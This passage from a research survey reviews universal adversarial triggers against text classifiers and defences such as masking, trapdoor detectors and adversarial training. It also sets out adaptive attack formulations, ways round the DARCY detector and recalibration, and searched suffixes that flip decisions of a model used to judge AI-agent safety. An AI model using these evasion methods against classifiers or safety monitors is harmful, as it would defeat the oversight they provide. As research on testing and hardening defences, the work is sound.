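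The prompt search seems to matter more than the vote among prompts. On SST, a single prompt trained with only the first reward lowered TrojLLM's success rate to 47.3%, slightly better than the full system's 50.6%. Adding the second reward raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 84.9% but also raised the attack's success rate to 63.9%, which the ensemble then lowered to the full system's level. On AG News and Yelp, the attack's success rates against the three versions were within three points of each other.

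Lou and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both much weaker than the models of 2026. On SST, CR-UTP raised clean accuracy by more than 10 points over plain masking and lowered TrojLLM's success rate by more than 30 points.

The prompt search took 3.8 hours on one graphics card, and the defender has to do it only once. With five prompts and 50 to 100 copies, voting then takes 250 to 500 runs of the classifier for each text. Certification uses 1,000 copies and takes about eight seconds per sentence. With the same total of 5,000 runs, five prompts achieved 58.1% certified accuracy and one prompt 54.5%. But CR-UTP takes its certificate from RanMASK, so strictly speaking the certificate covers a trigger that replaces existing words, not one that an attacker adds.

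Lou and colleagues also compared CR-UTP with adversarial training. Training against TrojLLM reduced TrojLLM's success rate from 91.88% to 80.68%, but TextFooler's only from 92.27% to 91.13%. CR-UTP did much better against both, which supports the claim that masking depends less on knowing the attack in advance. Adversarial training may work better than this comparison suggests, since the repeated retraining in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* more than halved attack success on a different SST classifier. Lou and colleagues also do not describe a search for triggers designed to beat the masked copies and the five prompts. An attacker could run one by averaging the loss over many randomly masked copies and all the prompts, which would favour triggers whose individual words work alone.

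## Detecting inputs that contain a trigger

Many universal triggers still worked on short reviews even with masking and voting. A detector only decides whether a text contains a trigger, so that a website can reject the text or pass it to a person. The classifier itself can stay as vulnerable as before.

The main argument for detection is that a universal trigger puts the same phrase in every attacked text and pushes them all towards the same label. Defenders can look for this pattern, which TextFooler's changes don't leave. A detector can also protect a classifier that is already in use, and it doesn't change the label of any text it lets through.

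Most research on detection deals with attacks that replace words. For example, *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo and Jang, 2022) built a benchmark from four popular word-level attacks. Far fewer methods are designed to detect triggers.

A detector's performance is measured by the share of attacks it catches and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary texts it flags. Many papers also give the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

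### Simple warning signs

A phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes" has high perplexity, but perplexity depends on the average loss over the whole text, so a short trigger has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. Suppose ordinary words have an average loss of 4 and each of three trigger words has a loss of 12. Adding the trigger raises the average from 4 to 5.2 in a 17-word review, but only to 4.1 in a 200-word article, which is well within the normal variation between articles.

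In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) used perplexity to detect attacks on a BERT model that grades spoken English tests from 0 to 6. Adding the same three words to the end of every answer raised the average grade by 0.51. Perplexity detected these answers with an F1 score of 0.68, barely better than the 0.67 from flagging every answer, since half of the test answers contained the phrase. The answers were transcripts from speech recognition software that gets about one word in five wrong, so ordinary answers probably had high perplexity too. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) reports higher scores, from 0.70 to 0.82, for phrases aimed at language models that grade text. Fluent triggers are harder to detect with perplexity. Those that Song and colleagues made for SNLI had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the real sentences.

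Rare words are a better sign of a trigger. One method replaces the rare words in a text with more common ones and flags the text if the prediction changes a lot. It scored 0.91 on the same transcripts, but it should do little against triggers like "nobody" or "tv", which are common words.

A detector can also delete the first few words of a text and compare the meaning of what remains with the meaning of the whole. This fails because deleting the start of a review that contains no trigger often changes its meaning too. The method also assumes that the trigger is at the start of the text.

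Detection by prediction uncertainty assumes that attacked texts are unlike the training data, so the classifier should be unsure about them. Le and colleagues tested both signals, along with a detector trained on triggers the defender had generated. The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for detecting triggers found by the ordinary gradient search of Wallace and colleagues. The RNN is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

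| Warning sign | SST, RNN | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | AG News, RNN | AG News, CNN | AG News, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning drift | 58.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Uncertainty | 50.8 | 86.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 27.5 |
| Detector trained on own triggers | 67.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 99.8 |

The uncertainty scores for BERT are far below 50%, so BERT was usually more certain about attacked texts than about ordinary ones. This makes sense, since the search selects words that maximize the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Reversing the rule to flag confident predictions wouldn't work for every classifier, because the CNN was usually less certain about attacked texts.

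### Learning from the defender's own triggers

The third method in the table is the most obvious. The defender runs the trigger search several times, adds the triggers it finds to ordinary texts, and trains a network to distinguish the altered texts from the originals. This works well on AG News but much less well on SST. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the many misleading regularities in SST, which give an attacker more triggers than a few searches will find.

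Raina and Gales detected their three-word phrase with an F1 score of 0.99, using a linear classifier with only 769 parameters applied to BERT's representation of the text. However, the training and test answers seem to have contained the same phrase, so this probably tested only whether the classifier could recognise a known trigger. In a more informative experiment, they trained a detector on synonym swaps in Twitter messages and tested it on messages with three added words. It scored 0.81, slightly below its 0.84 on the swaps. The two kinds of attack apparently disturb the representation in similar ways.

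Another test used an adaptive attack that rejected any word the detector caught. For synonym swaps on IMDB, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 19%. The universal phrase lost less of its effect and still raised grades by 0.23, nearly half the original increase.

### Removing one word at a time

A trigger word has an unusually large influence on the prediction, and a defender can measure this without training anything. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes LBD-UAA, which removes each word in turn, runs the classifier on the rest and records a loss. For an attacked review that began "ransacked sorriest garbage", the loss was 1.9 with "ransacked" removed and 7.1 with "by" removed. In an ordinary text the losses should be closer together. LBD-UAA flags a text when the gap between the highest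 and lowest losses exceeds 1.2.

With a bidirectional LSTM, the method detected 99.6% of attacks on AG News with 6.8% false alarms, and 99.5% on SST with 28.6% false alarms. Short reviews can trigger false alarms because removing an ordinary word such as "delightful" can change the loss as much as removing a trigger word. An extra check on the lowest value roughly halved the false alarms on these reviews.

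The test favoured detection because it included only successful attacks and ordinary texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The loss is also hard to interpret, since the value of 7.1 for an attacked review appears to be the loss for the correct label, which a defender wouldn't know. With two labels, the defender could use the one the classifier rejected, but AG News has four topics, so there would be three rejected labels to choose from.

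LBD-UAA also relies on single words having a large effect on the classifier's output. If any two words of a three-word trigger are enough to fool the classifier, removing one word changes the output little. The masking experiments on SST suggest that such triggers are common, and an attacker who knows about LBD-UAA could search for them.

### Checking whether models agree

*TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) flags a text when several related models disagree about it. It splits the classifier's embedding layer into parts and combines each part with the same later layers to make a separate model. The models are trained together, which should make them agree on ordinary texts, while an attack made for the full classifier should affect each one differently.

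For a CNN trained on IMDB, TREATED caught about 96% of attacks by TextFooler and two other methods, with 5% to 6% false alarms. It did much worse elsewhere, catching 62% of PWWS attacks on an SST classifier with 20% false alarms, and 69% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa with 14% false alarms.

The paper calls TREATED a universal defence because it is meant to handle many kinds of attack, from changed characters to changed words, but its experiments used only input-specific attacks. It may work less well on triggers, which often transfer between models trained on the same data. If a trigger causes all of the related models to give the same wrong label, their outputs match and TREATED lets the text through.

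### Planting words for the attacker to find

DARCY, which Le and colleagues published in 2021, plants triggers in the classifier before an attack. Each planted word is a trapdoor, a weakness that attack searches are likely to find and that the defender can recognise. The idea comes from image classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the original method, which compares a network's activity on each input with the activity that the planted weaknesses produce.

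DARCY begins by choosing trapdoor words for each label *L*. It trains the classifier for one pass through the data, draws about 300 candidate words at random and puts each one in front of training texts that have other labels. It then selects the word *w* that gives the lowest value of

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}:\,y\neq L}\;\sum_{L'\neq L} d\big(F^*(w;\mathbf{x}),\,\mathbf{C}_{L'}\big)$$

Here *F*\* is the output of the classifier's last layer, **C**<sub>L′</sub> is the average of that output over texts labelled *L′*, and *d* measures similarity. If *L* is "positive", a low value means the word already makes negative reviews look less like other negative reviews, so it is easy to turn into a trapdoor. "Awful" would be a poor choice. DARCY repeats the selection until each label has *K* trapdoors. It draws candidates from words whose embeddings are close to the label's existing trapdoors and far from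 those of other labels, so that trapdoors for different labels don't interfere. Finding five words per label took 14 seconds for MR and 96 seconds for AG News.

The next step is adversarial training in reverse. Suppose the trapdoor words for "positive" are "queen" and "gambit". DARCY adds them to a sample of negative reviews, deliberately labels these "positive", and trains the classifier on them together with the ordinary texts. The training minimises

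$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trapdoor}}$$

where γ sets how much the trapdoor texts count. The classifier now has a strong, artificial habit of answering "positive" when it meets these words. An attacker who searches for words that turn negative reviews positive will tend to end up at "queen", "gambit" or words with a similar effect.

Finally, DARCY trains a second network, the detector, to tell trapdoor texts from ordinary ones using the output of the classifier's last layer. This can catch attacks that use a neighbouring word instead of the trapdoor word itself, which a simpler search for the exact words would miss.

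### Six kinds of attacker

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets with an RNN, a CNN and BERT, and imagined six attackers with different knowledge and skill.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows and does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Has the classifier's parameters but doesn't know about trapdoors | AUC of 94.5% to 100% with five trapdoors per label |
| Advanced | Also skips the 20 strongest candidates at each step of the search | AUC of 83% to 100% with five trapdoors |
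| Adaptive | Knows that trapdoors exist and trains an imitation of the detector | DARCY catches almost nothing with one trapdoor, over 98% with ten |
| Advanced adaptive | Trains an imitation and skips strong candidates | The share caught falls by up to 20% with five or fewer trapdoors, but holds with 15 |
| Oracle | Has the detector too, and searches for triggers it misses | Detection falls sharply with any number of trapdoors |
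| Black-box | Has neither network, and attacks a copy of the classifier | Trapdoors carry over to the copy to some degree, except on SST |

Against the novice attacker, the AUC with five trapdoors averaged 98.5% and was near 99% or higher in most cases. The false-alarm rate averaged 3.1% over the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and reached 11% for the CNN on AG News. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

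One DARCY trapdoor per label isn't enough against the advanced attacker. On SST with the RNN, a single trapdoor per label caught 39.6% of attacks, while five caught 89.4% with 3.2% false alarms. The detector trained on the defender's own triggers caught only 35.9%. But for BERT on MR, that detector did better than DARCY, catching 95.2% of attacks compared with 85.3%, with about the same false-alarm rate.

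Chen and colleagues report that LBD-UAA catches more attacks than DARCY on SST and MR, but they compare LBD-UAA's results on the ordinary search with DARCY's results on the advanced attacker. DARCY caught 100% of the ordinary search's attacks on SST with the RNN, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. LBD-UAA's real advantage is that the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

The oracle result is the most worrying for DARCY because it shows that the defence depends on keeping the detector secret. A company that publishes its classifier could still keep the detector on its own servers, but an attacker might find other ways round it. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) designed an attack specifically against DARCY. It reduced the share of attacks DARCY caught from 99.5% to 1.7% on MR reviews with a CNN.

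The same researchers repeated the ordinary trigger search against DARCY with five trapdoors. DARCY still caught 85% to 100% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate averaged 16%, about five times the average Le and colleagues found. Adding more trapdoors also has a drawback, since 50 of them lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 35%. DARCY did no better than guessing against TextFooler and PWWS, which is unsurprising because it was designed to detect triggers.

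DARCY's design also limits it to attackers who search the protected classifier or a close copy of it. Someone who picks "tv" by counting words in SNLI's public training data does no such search, so they are not especially likely to pick a trapdoor.

Researchers have since applied honeypots to chat models. *HoneyTrap* (2026) draws attackers into unproductive conversations, and *HoneyRoute* (2026) diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model.

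### A trigger at the end of a news article

Le and colleagues also tested DARCY on fake news. They trained a CNN on more than 4,000 articles, and it labelled 75% of test articles correctly. Adding three words to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. The paper describes a single fixed trigger, but the attack presumably used two, one to make real articles look fake and one to make fake articles look real. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks on average, without assuming that the trigger would come at the end.

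They then asked 78 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to spend at least a minute reading an article and rate its readability from 1 to 10.

| Length of article | Rating without trigger | Rating with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 100 words | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 250 words | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 500 words | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The researchers conclude that the trigger only slightly reduces readability, and the figures support this, but a reader can find an article readable and still wonder about three stray words at the end. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study of contract clauses had to pick out the altered sentence, which is closer to what a moderator has to do.

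### What a 2% false-alarm rate means

Nearly all these experiments used about as many attacked texts as ordinary ones. On a real website, attacks are probably much rarer, and this changes what an alarm is worth. If a share π of texts contain a trigger, and the detector catches a share *t* of those and flags a share *f* of ordinary texts, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

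Suppose a site receives 100,000 texts and one in 1,000 is an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 2% false-alarm rate flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary texts, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real. Catching the last attack would barely change that share. To make half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a rate that DARCY with five trapdoors reached only with BERT on AG News.

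The same arithmetic applies to an example in *TREATED*, in which related models agree on 95% of ordinary texts and 10% of attacks. *TREATED* gives a 94.7% probability that a text on which the models disagree is an attack, but this assumes that half of all texts are attacks. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the probability is 1.8%.

Whether 20 false alarms for each attack caught are too many depends on what happens to the flagged texts. Blocking them all would block 2% of honest texts, which few sites would accept. Having people read 2,097 texts to find 99 attacks may be reasonable for a fake-news detector, and is less work than reading all 100,000. A larger share of the alarms would be real during a mass attack, which a published trigger makes easy. If one text in ten contained the trigger, about 85% of the alarms would be real.

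The detectors above judge each text separately, but comparing flagged texts with each other could also help, because attackers reuse triggers. If 99 of the flagged texts share the same three odd words, this comparison should reveal the phrase quickly, and the site can then block it. An attacker can respond by rotating many triggers, but each new one requires another search.

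## Where the defences disagree and how they compare

DARCY catches most universal triggers but does no better than guessing against synonym swaps. The synonym encoder SEM stops most swaps, but nobody seems to have tested it against triggers. These defences were tested against different attacks, with different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and they have different drawbacks, so their published results can't simply be ranked.

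### Replaced words and added words

A defence against replaced words may also help against added ones, because both kinds of attack use words to which the classifier gives too much weight. The detector that Raina and Gales trained on synonym swaps recognised texts with three added words almost as well.

But defences that work against one kind of attack have mostly not protected against the other when researchers tested both. On SST, plain masking halved TextFooler's success rate, but the triggers of Wallace and colleagues still worked 80% of the time. Training on TrojLLM's triggers had almost no effect on TextFooler. The table shows which attacks researchers have used against each defence. A dash means no known test, though one may exist.

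| Defence | Swaps or edits made for each text | Universal triggers | Universal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on swaps or shifted embeddings (A2T, MPAT, FreeLB) | TextFooler, PWWS and others | – | – |
| Training on triggers | TextFooler (almost no protection) | Gradient search, TrojLLM | – |
| Synonym encoding (SEM) | PWWS, genetic search | – | – |
| Rewriting (ATINTER) | TextFooler, PWWS and others | – | – |
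| Voting with synonyms (SAFER, DNE) | TextFooler, genetic search | – | – |
| Voting over masked copies (RanMASK, CR-UTP) | TextFooler, DeepWordBug | Gradient search, TrojLLM | – |
| Trapdoors (DARCY) | TextFooler, PWWS (no better than guessing) | Gradient search | – |
| Disagreement between models (TREATED) | TextFooler, PWWS and others | – | – |

The last column is empty even though SEM and FreeLB look well suited to stopping universal replacement.

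One experiment could fill most of the gaps. Researchers would train BERT on SST and AG News, apply each defence, and attack every version with TextFooler, a new search for triggers of one, three and eight words, and a set of universal replacement rules. The existing evidence suggests that the ranking of the defences would change with the attack. If it stayed about the same, results on word swaps would be a fair guide to how well the defences work against triggers.

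### What the attacker knows

A defence can look much stronger than it is when tested on stored attacks made to fool a different model, as the A2T-trained model did on Yelp.

Even a new search can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrate this by changing a classifier's temperature *T*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax:

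$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a review scores 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and deleting "delightful" changes the scores to 1.5 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 95% to 88%, so TextFooler ranks the word as important. At a temperature of 0.1, both probabilities are within a few billionths of 100%, so they give the search almost no guidance. The predicted labels are the same at either temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

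Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, trained on MR film reviews. TextFooler left the ordinary model with 17.8% accuracy and the low-temperature version with 54.4%, although the two always agree on a text's label. The attacker can undo the effect by fitting a new temperature to some ordinary labelled texts, running the search on the rescaled model and submitting the results to the low-temperature version. Doing so brought accuracy back down to 17.8%.

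Developers can also create this illusion by accident. One adversarial training method rescales the gradient at every update, which left the model 99.97% confident on average. Its accuracy under TextFooler seemed to be 56.5%, but recalibration lowered it to 18.4%. Accuracy was 52.5% on texts that had fooled the ordinary model, so a test that only reused those texts would have missed most of the weakness. When FreeLB was trained without the rescaling, its accuracy stayed at 19.5% after recalibration.

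Voting can similarly make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) masked 5% of the words in copies of AG News items. Under the TextFooler attack, BERT's accuracy was 68.6% when they took a vote across the copies but 21.5% when they averaged the copies' scores, barely above the 19.1% of undefended BERT.

A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. This matters especially for universal attacks, since an attacker who searches only once can afford a slow search. For a trigger, the attacker would solve

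$$\min_{\mathbf{t}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(D_r(\mathbf{t};\mathbf{x}))) + \lambda\, s(\mathbf{t};\mathbf{x})\big]$$

where *D* is whatever the defence does to the text, *r* stands for its random choices, *s* is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much that score counts. What this requires depends on the defence:

- **Adversarial training** leaves the text alone, so the attacker runs a new search against the finished model, from several starting points, with recalibrated scores and with longer triggers.
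- **Synonym encoding** requires a search through the encoder that tries only words used as codes.
- **Masking and voting** require the attacker to average the loss over many random copies and all the prompts, using scores instead of votes.
- **Rewriting** requires a search that queries the rewriter and classifier as one system.
- **Detection** requires λ above zero, and a trigger succeeds only if it fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

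Hauser and colleagues did not attack their own randomised defence in this way, but they expect it would be hard because the search would get less reliable feedback. The temperature experiments are a reason to be cautious about that expectation, because the attacker in those experiments restored the feedback with little effort.

Tests of these defences also need to limit what the defender knows about the attack, because real attackers don't share their synonym lists. When Li and colleagues gave defences the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE.

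Some defenders object that real attackers rarely know the whole system, but some adaptations don't require that knowledge. Raina and colleagues point out that recalibration only requires sending ordinary texts to a service, which looks innocent.

Researchers could measure how much each defence depends on secrecy by testing it against three attackers with equal numbers of queries. The first would reuse stored attacks, the second would search for new ones without knowing about the defence, and the third would know everything except the defence's random choices. If the third did much better than the second, the defence would depend on secrecy, and its users would need to plan for its details leaking.

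### Clean accuracy and computing time

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under the same limits. An attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review. The attacker could choose from 50 synonyms per word and send 50 queries for each word of the text. The altered text also had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. No defence could use the attacker's synonym list, and defences that combine predictions had to average scores. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the defences. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

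| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Training on stored attacks | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

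FreeLB++, their own version of FreeLB, removes the limit ε on the size of the embedding shift and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. After *t* steps of size α, the shift can be no larger than about *t*α, so the number of steps now determines how far the search can go. On AG News, clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps and robustness was highest with 30, and both fell when the search went much further.

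On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB++ beat RanMASK by 13.6 points, the gain the paper highlights. Training on stored attacks did slightly better than RanMASK, so FreeLB++ led the second-best defence by 12.9 points. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK beat FreeLB++ by 7.7 points. FreeLB++ is still the best defence overall in this comparison, and it improved clean accuracy on both datasets.

The two methods also add computation at different stages. FreeLB++ needs about 30 passes through the model for each training update on AG News, but only one pass per text afterwards. RanMASK adds computation every time it classifies a text, and used 100 copies of each AG News item. Generating real attacks during training can be slower still. Hauser and colleagues took 19 minutes to train BERT on AG News normally, five and a half hours with random synonym replacements and 160 hours with attacks generated during training.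 TextFooler then succeeded 35% of the time against the model trained on generated attacks, compared with 52% against the one trained with random replacements.

Wang and Lin (2025) reached a very different ranking in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They tested four models, with up to 567 million parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and commonsense questions. They attacked entire test sets with TextFooler and, on most tasks, TextBugger, which can also misspell words. All eight defences they compared are training methods, so the benchmark has no synonym encoder, voting defence or detector.

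The winner was TTSO++, their version of a method called TTSO that Raina and colleagues had proposed. TTSO trains the classifier with a high temperature, which brings the probabilities closer together. The model compensates by pushing its scores further apart, and this should make the label harder to change. TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

*H* is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. (One passage in the paper describes the opposite rule, with lower temperatures for uncertain texts, but the formula and the later explanation agree.)

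With DeBERTa on MR, accuracy under TextFooler was 9.9% with no defence, 8.6% with FreeLB, 47.8% with TTSO and 49.4% with TTSO++. TTSO++ lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Training RoBERTa on SST took 1.1 times as long as normal with TTSO++ and 2.6 times as long with FreeLB. The gains were smaller on commonsense questions, where TTSO++ raised accuracy under attack from 48.2% to 50.9% on one dataset and from 58.0% to 63.0% on the other.

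Much of this lead may not be real. A model trained at a high temperature and then used at a normal one is extremely confident. Wang and Lin ran both attacks with default settings, which don't recalibrate the model. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on MR at a temperature of 200, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after. The ordinary model had 18.8%, so only 8 points of the apparent 38-point gain were real. At a temperature of 10, as in TTSO, recalibrated accuracy was 23.2%, less than half of Wang and Lin's 47.8%, though the training settings differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. On the full AG News dataset, higher training temperatures made the model less robust.

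The improvement from TTSO to TTSO++ is also doubtful. With two labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain gains of one to three points. Results at high temperatures often varied by that much between training runs in Raina and colleagues' experiments.

The benchmarks don't settle whether adversarial training works. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, and they ran FreeLB with 5 steps, although 30 worked best for Li and colleagues on AG News. Neither benchmark includes a universal attack.

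How much clean accuracy a defender should give up depends on how common attacks are. If a defence costs *c* points of clean accuracy and gains *g* points under attack, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of attacked texts is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On AG News, RanMASK lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raises accuracy under TextFooler by 18.8, so it is worth using if more than 13% of texts are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. FreeLB++ has no such threshold on these datasets because it does not lower clean accuracy, though training it still costs money.

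A better benchmark would give every defence the same training time and the same number of passes per text. It would include both FreeLB++ and TTSO++, recalibrate the scores before each attack and add a trigger search. Plotting clean accuracy against accuracy under attack would show which defences are worse than another on both measures. The choice among the rest would depend on how much harm errors on clean and attacked texts cause the defender.

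### Which attacks count

Jin and colleagues present TextFooler as an attack that preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label a person would give it. Hauser and colleagues disagree, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed people 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning had survived. The average rating was 3.5 for TextFooler's swaps and 2.7 for PWWS's. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps reached "somewhat agree".

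If a share *q* of swaps is acceptable and one bad swap makes a text invalid, then a text with *i* swaps is valid with probability *qⁱ*. For TextFooler this is 24% with one swap, 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Hauser and colleagues averaged this probability over the number of swaps in real attacks to estimate the share of valid texts. The calculation assumes that swaps are independent. They aren't, and Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is therefore too high.

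Automatic filters don't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee found that a standard program for comparing sentences gave about the same similarity scores whether they replaced words with antonyms or synonyms. The 2021 benchmark uses the same program for its similarity limit of 0.84, so some of its attacks are probably invalid too.

One reply is that a garbled review can keep its label, as Dyrmishi and colleagues found for TextFooler. But their participants identified 60% of the texts across all nine attacks as computer-altered.

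Whether it matters that readers notice the altered text depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone sharing an illegal PDF with readers who know the text has been altered and don't mind. A company hiding an unfair clause in a contract would strongly prefer that readers not notice the alteration.

Another reply is that classifiers also fail when people choose the words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human participants fooled a classifier 48.8% of the time by substituting words in reviews. This suggests that poor synonym lists don't fully explain the failures, although the success rate alone doesn't measure whether the reviews kept their meaning.

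Defences appear much less effective when the attack has to follow stricter rules. TextFooler normally compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser and colleagues made it compare every version with the original, and then raised the required similarity. The table gives TextFooler's success rates on AG News, in per cent, against ordinary BERT and against BERT trained on random synonym replacements.

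| Version of TextFooler | Ordinary BERT | Trained on random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0 | 52.4 |
| Compares with the original text | 25.0 | 16.1 |
| Also requires much closer synonyms | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The training prevents 35% to 40% of successful attacks in every row, but that is 33 percentage points in the first row and only 3 in the last. The strictest version probably underestimates the danger, since high similarity limits also exclude some swaps that people accept. Still, a defender who gives up clean accuracy to stop synonym swaps may gain much less than the published success rates suggest.

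Invalid attacks can also harm a defence directly. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on examples from their stricter version did not. This dispute could weaken the case for synonym encoding the most, and the case for defences against triggers the least, provided the triggers contain no opinions or negations.

Human readers could settle much of this. Several people who had not seen the original would label each altered text, and an attack would count only if most of them gave the original label. Researchers would then recalculate the results for every defence using only those texts, for both swaps and triggers. They could also ask the readers whether each text looked altered and report the answers separately, since only some attackers need to avoid suspicion.

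## Universal attacks on large language models

Most of the classifiers described so far learned one task from labelled examples. Developers can now ask a general language model for a label instead, and they also rely on chat models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Fixed phrases can mislead models used in any of these ways, but the meaning of "universal" varies between them.

### Three settings

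BERT and its relatives usually classify with a classification head, an extra final layer that turns the model's representation of a text into a score for each label. A prompted model has no such layer and instead answers with a word or a number when the developer puts a question or a blank next to the text. Lou and colleagues used random masking to defend a model of this kind. A chat model gives no label, but it sorts requests into two classes by refusing some and answering others.

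| Setting | Where the decision appears | What a universal attack works across |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | A score for each label | Inputs to one classifier |
| Prompted classifier or judge | The word or number given as the answer | Inputs, and sometimes different questions put to the same model |
| Chat model | Refusal or compliance | Harmful requests |

In every row, universality is separate from whether the attack also works on other models. Papers on chat models often call attacks that work across models "universal" too, which has caused much of the disagreement about these papers.

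### Triggers made without knowing the task

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, compared prompted models to models with classification heads. For the prompted models, they placed a blank next to each text and trained RoBERTa-large to fill it with a word that stood for the label, such as "good" or "bad" for a film review. Training used only 16 examples per label on most tasks.

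The attacker in this experiment never saw the tasks. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on the public version of RoBERTa. They hid words in ordinary Wikipedia text and chose trigger tokens that made the model worse at guessing the hidden words. For the classification heads, they adapted the search to disturb the representation that the head uses. They then added the triggers to texts from six tasks, including fake news and hate speech detection. The table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, for five-token triggers.

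| Model | Triggers found by search | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 49.9 | 17.7 |
| Classification head | 9.3 | 7.0 |

An attack counted as successful if any one of three triggers changed the prediction, which partly explains why random words scored so high. Triggers found by search still did clearly better than random words on the prompted models, but only slightly better on the others.

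Xu and colleagues attribute this to how much each kind of training changes the model. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so further training on that task changes it little and its old weaknesses survive. Training a classification head changes the representation a great deal, so triggers found beforehand stop working. A search on the finished classifier still succeeds, as it did on DistilBERT, but the attacker can't find the triggers in advance on the public model.

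The success rates behind the 49.9% also varied widely. On AG News the average was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points across four prompt templates. Templates with words around the blank resisted the attack better than a bare blank, and more training examples weakened it. The triggers still had an average success rate of 41% when transferred to prompted versions of BERT-large.

Many of the triggers look like leftover pieces of web pages, and Xu and colleagues think the model learned false associations from badly cleaned training data. If so, the cause is again the training data, but here the developer of the classifier didn't choose that data and can't rebalance it.

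Later work looked for other triggers of this type. *LinkPrompt* (2024) aimed for triggers with more natural wording. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, studied models that classify text by scoring label words. *FlipJev* reports that their suffixes lowered the accuracy of open models on several tasks.

### One model that answers many questions

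A prompted model may serve thousands of applications that differ only in their question, so one phrase could affect them all, whereas a classifier with one task can fail only at that task. *FlipJev* tested this on Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer to the developer's question and writes no text. Developers use it to route requests, filter content and check whether AI agents are behaving safely.

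Common prompt injections, which are instructions placed in the text to be judged, changed none of Jev's correct decisions in 10,240 tests on emails. Suffixes found by search, one for each of nine datasets, flipped its decisions on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note added in the same place flipped none. The suffixes' success rate ranged from 10% on AG News to 67% on patent abstracts.

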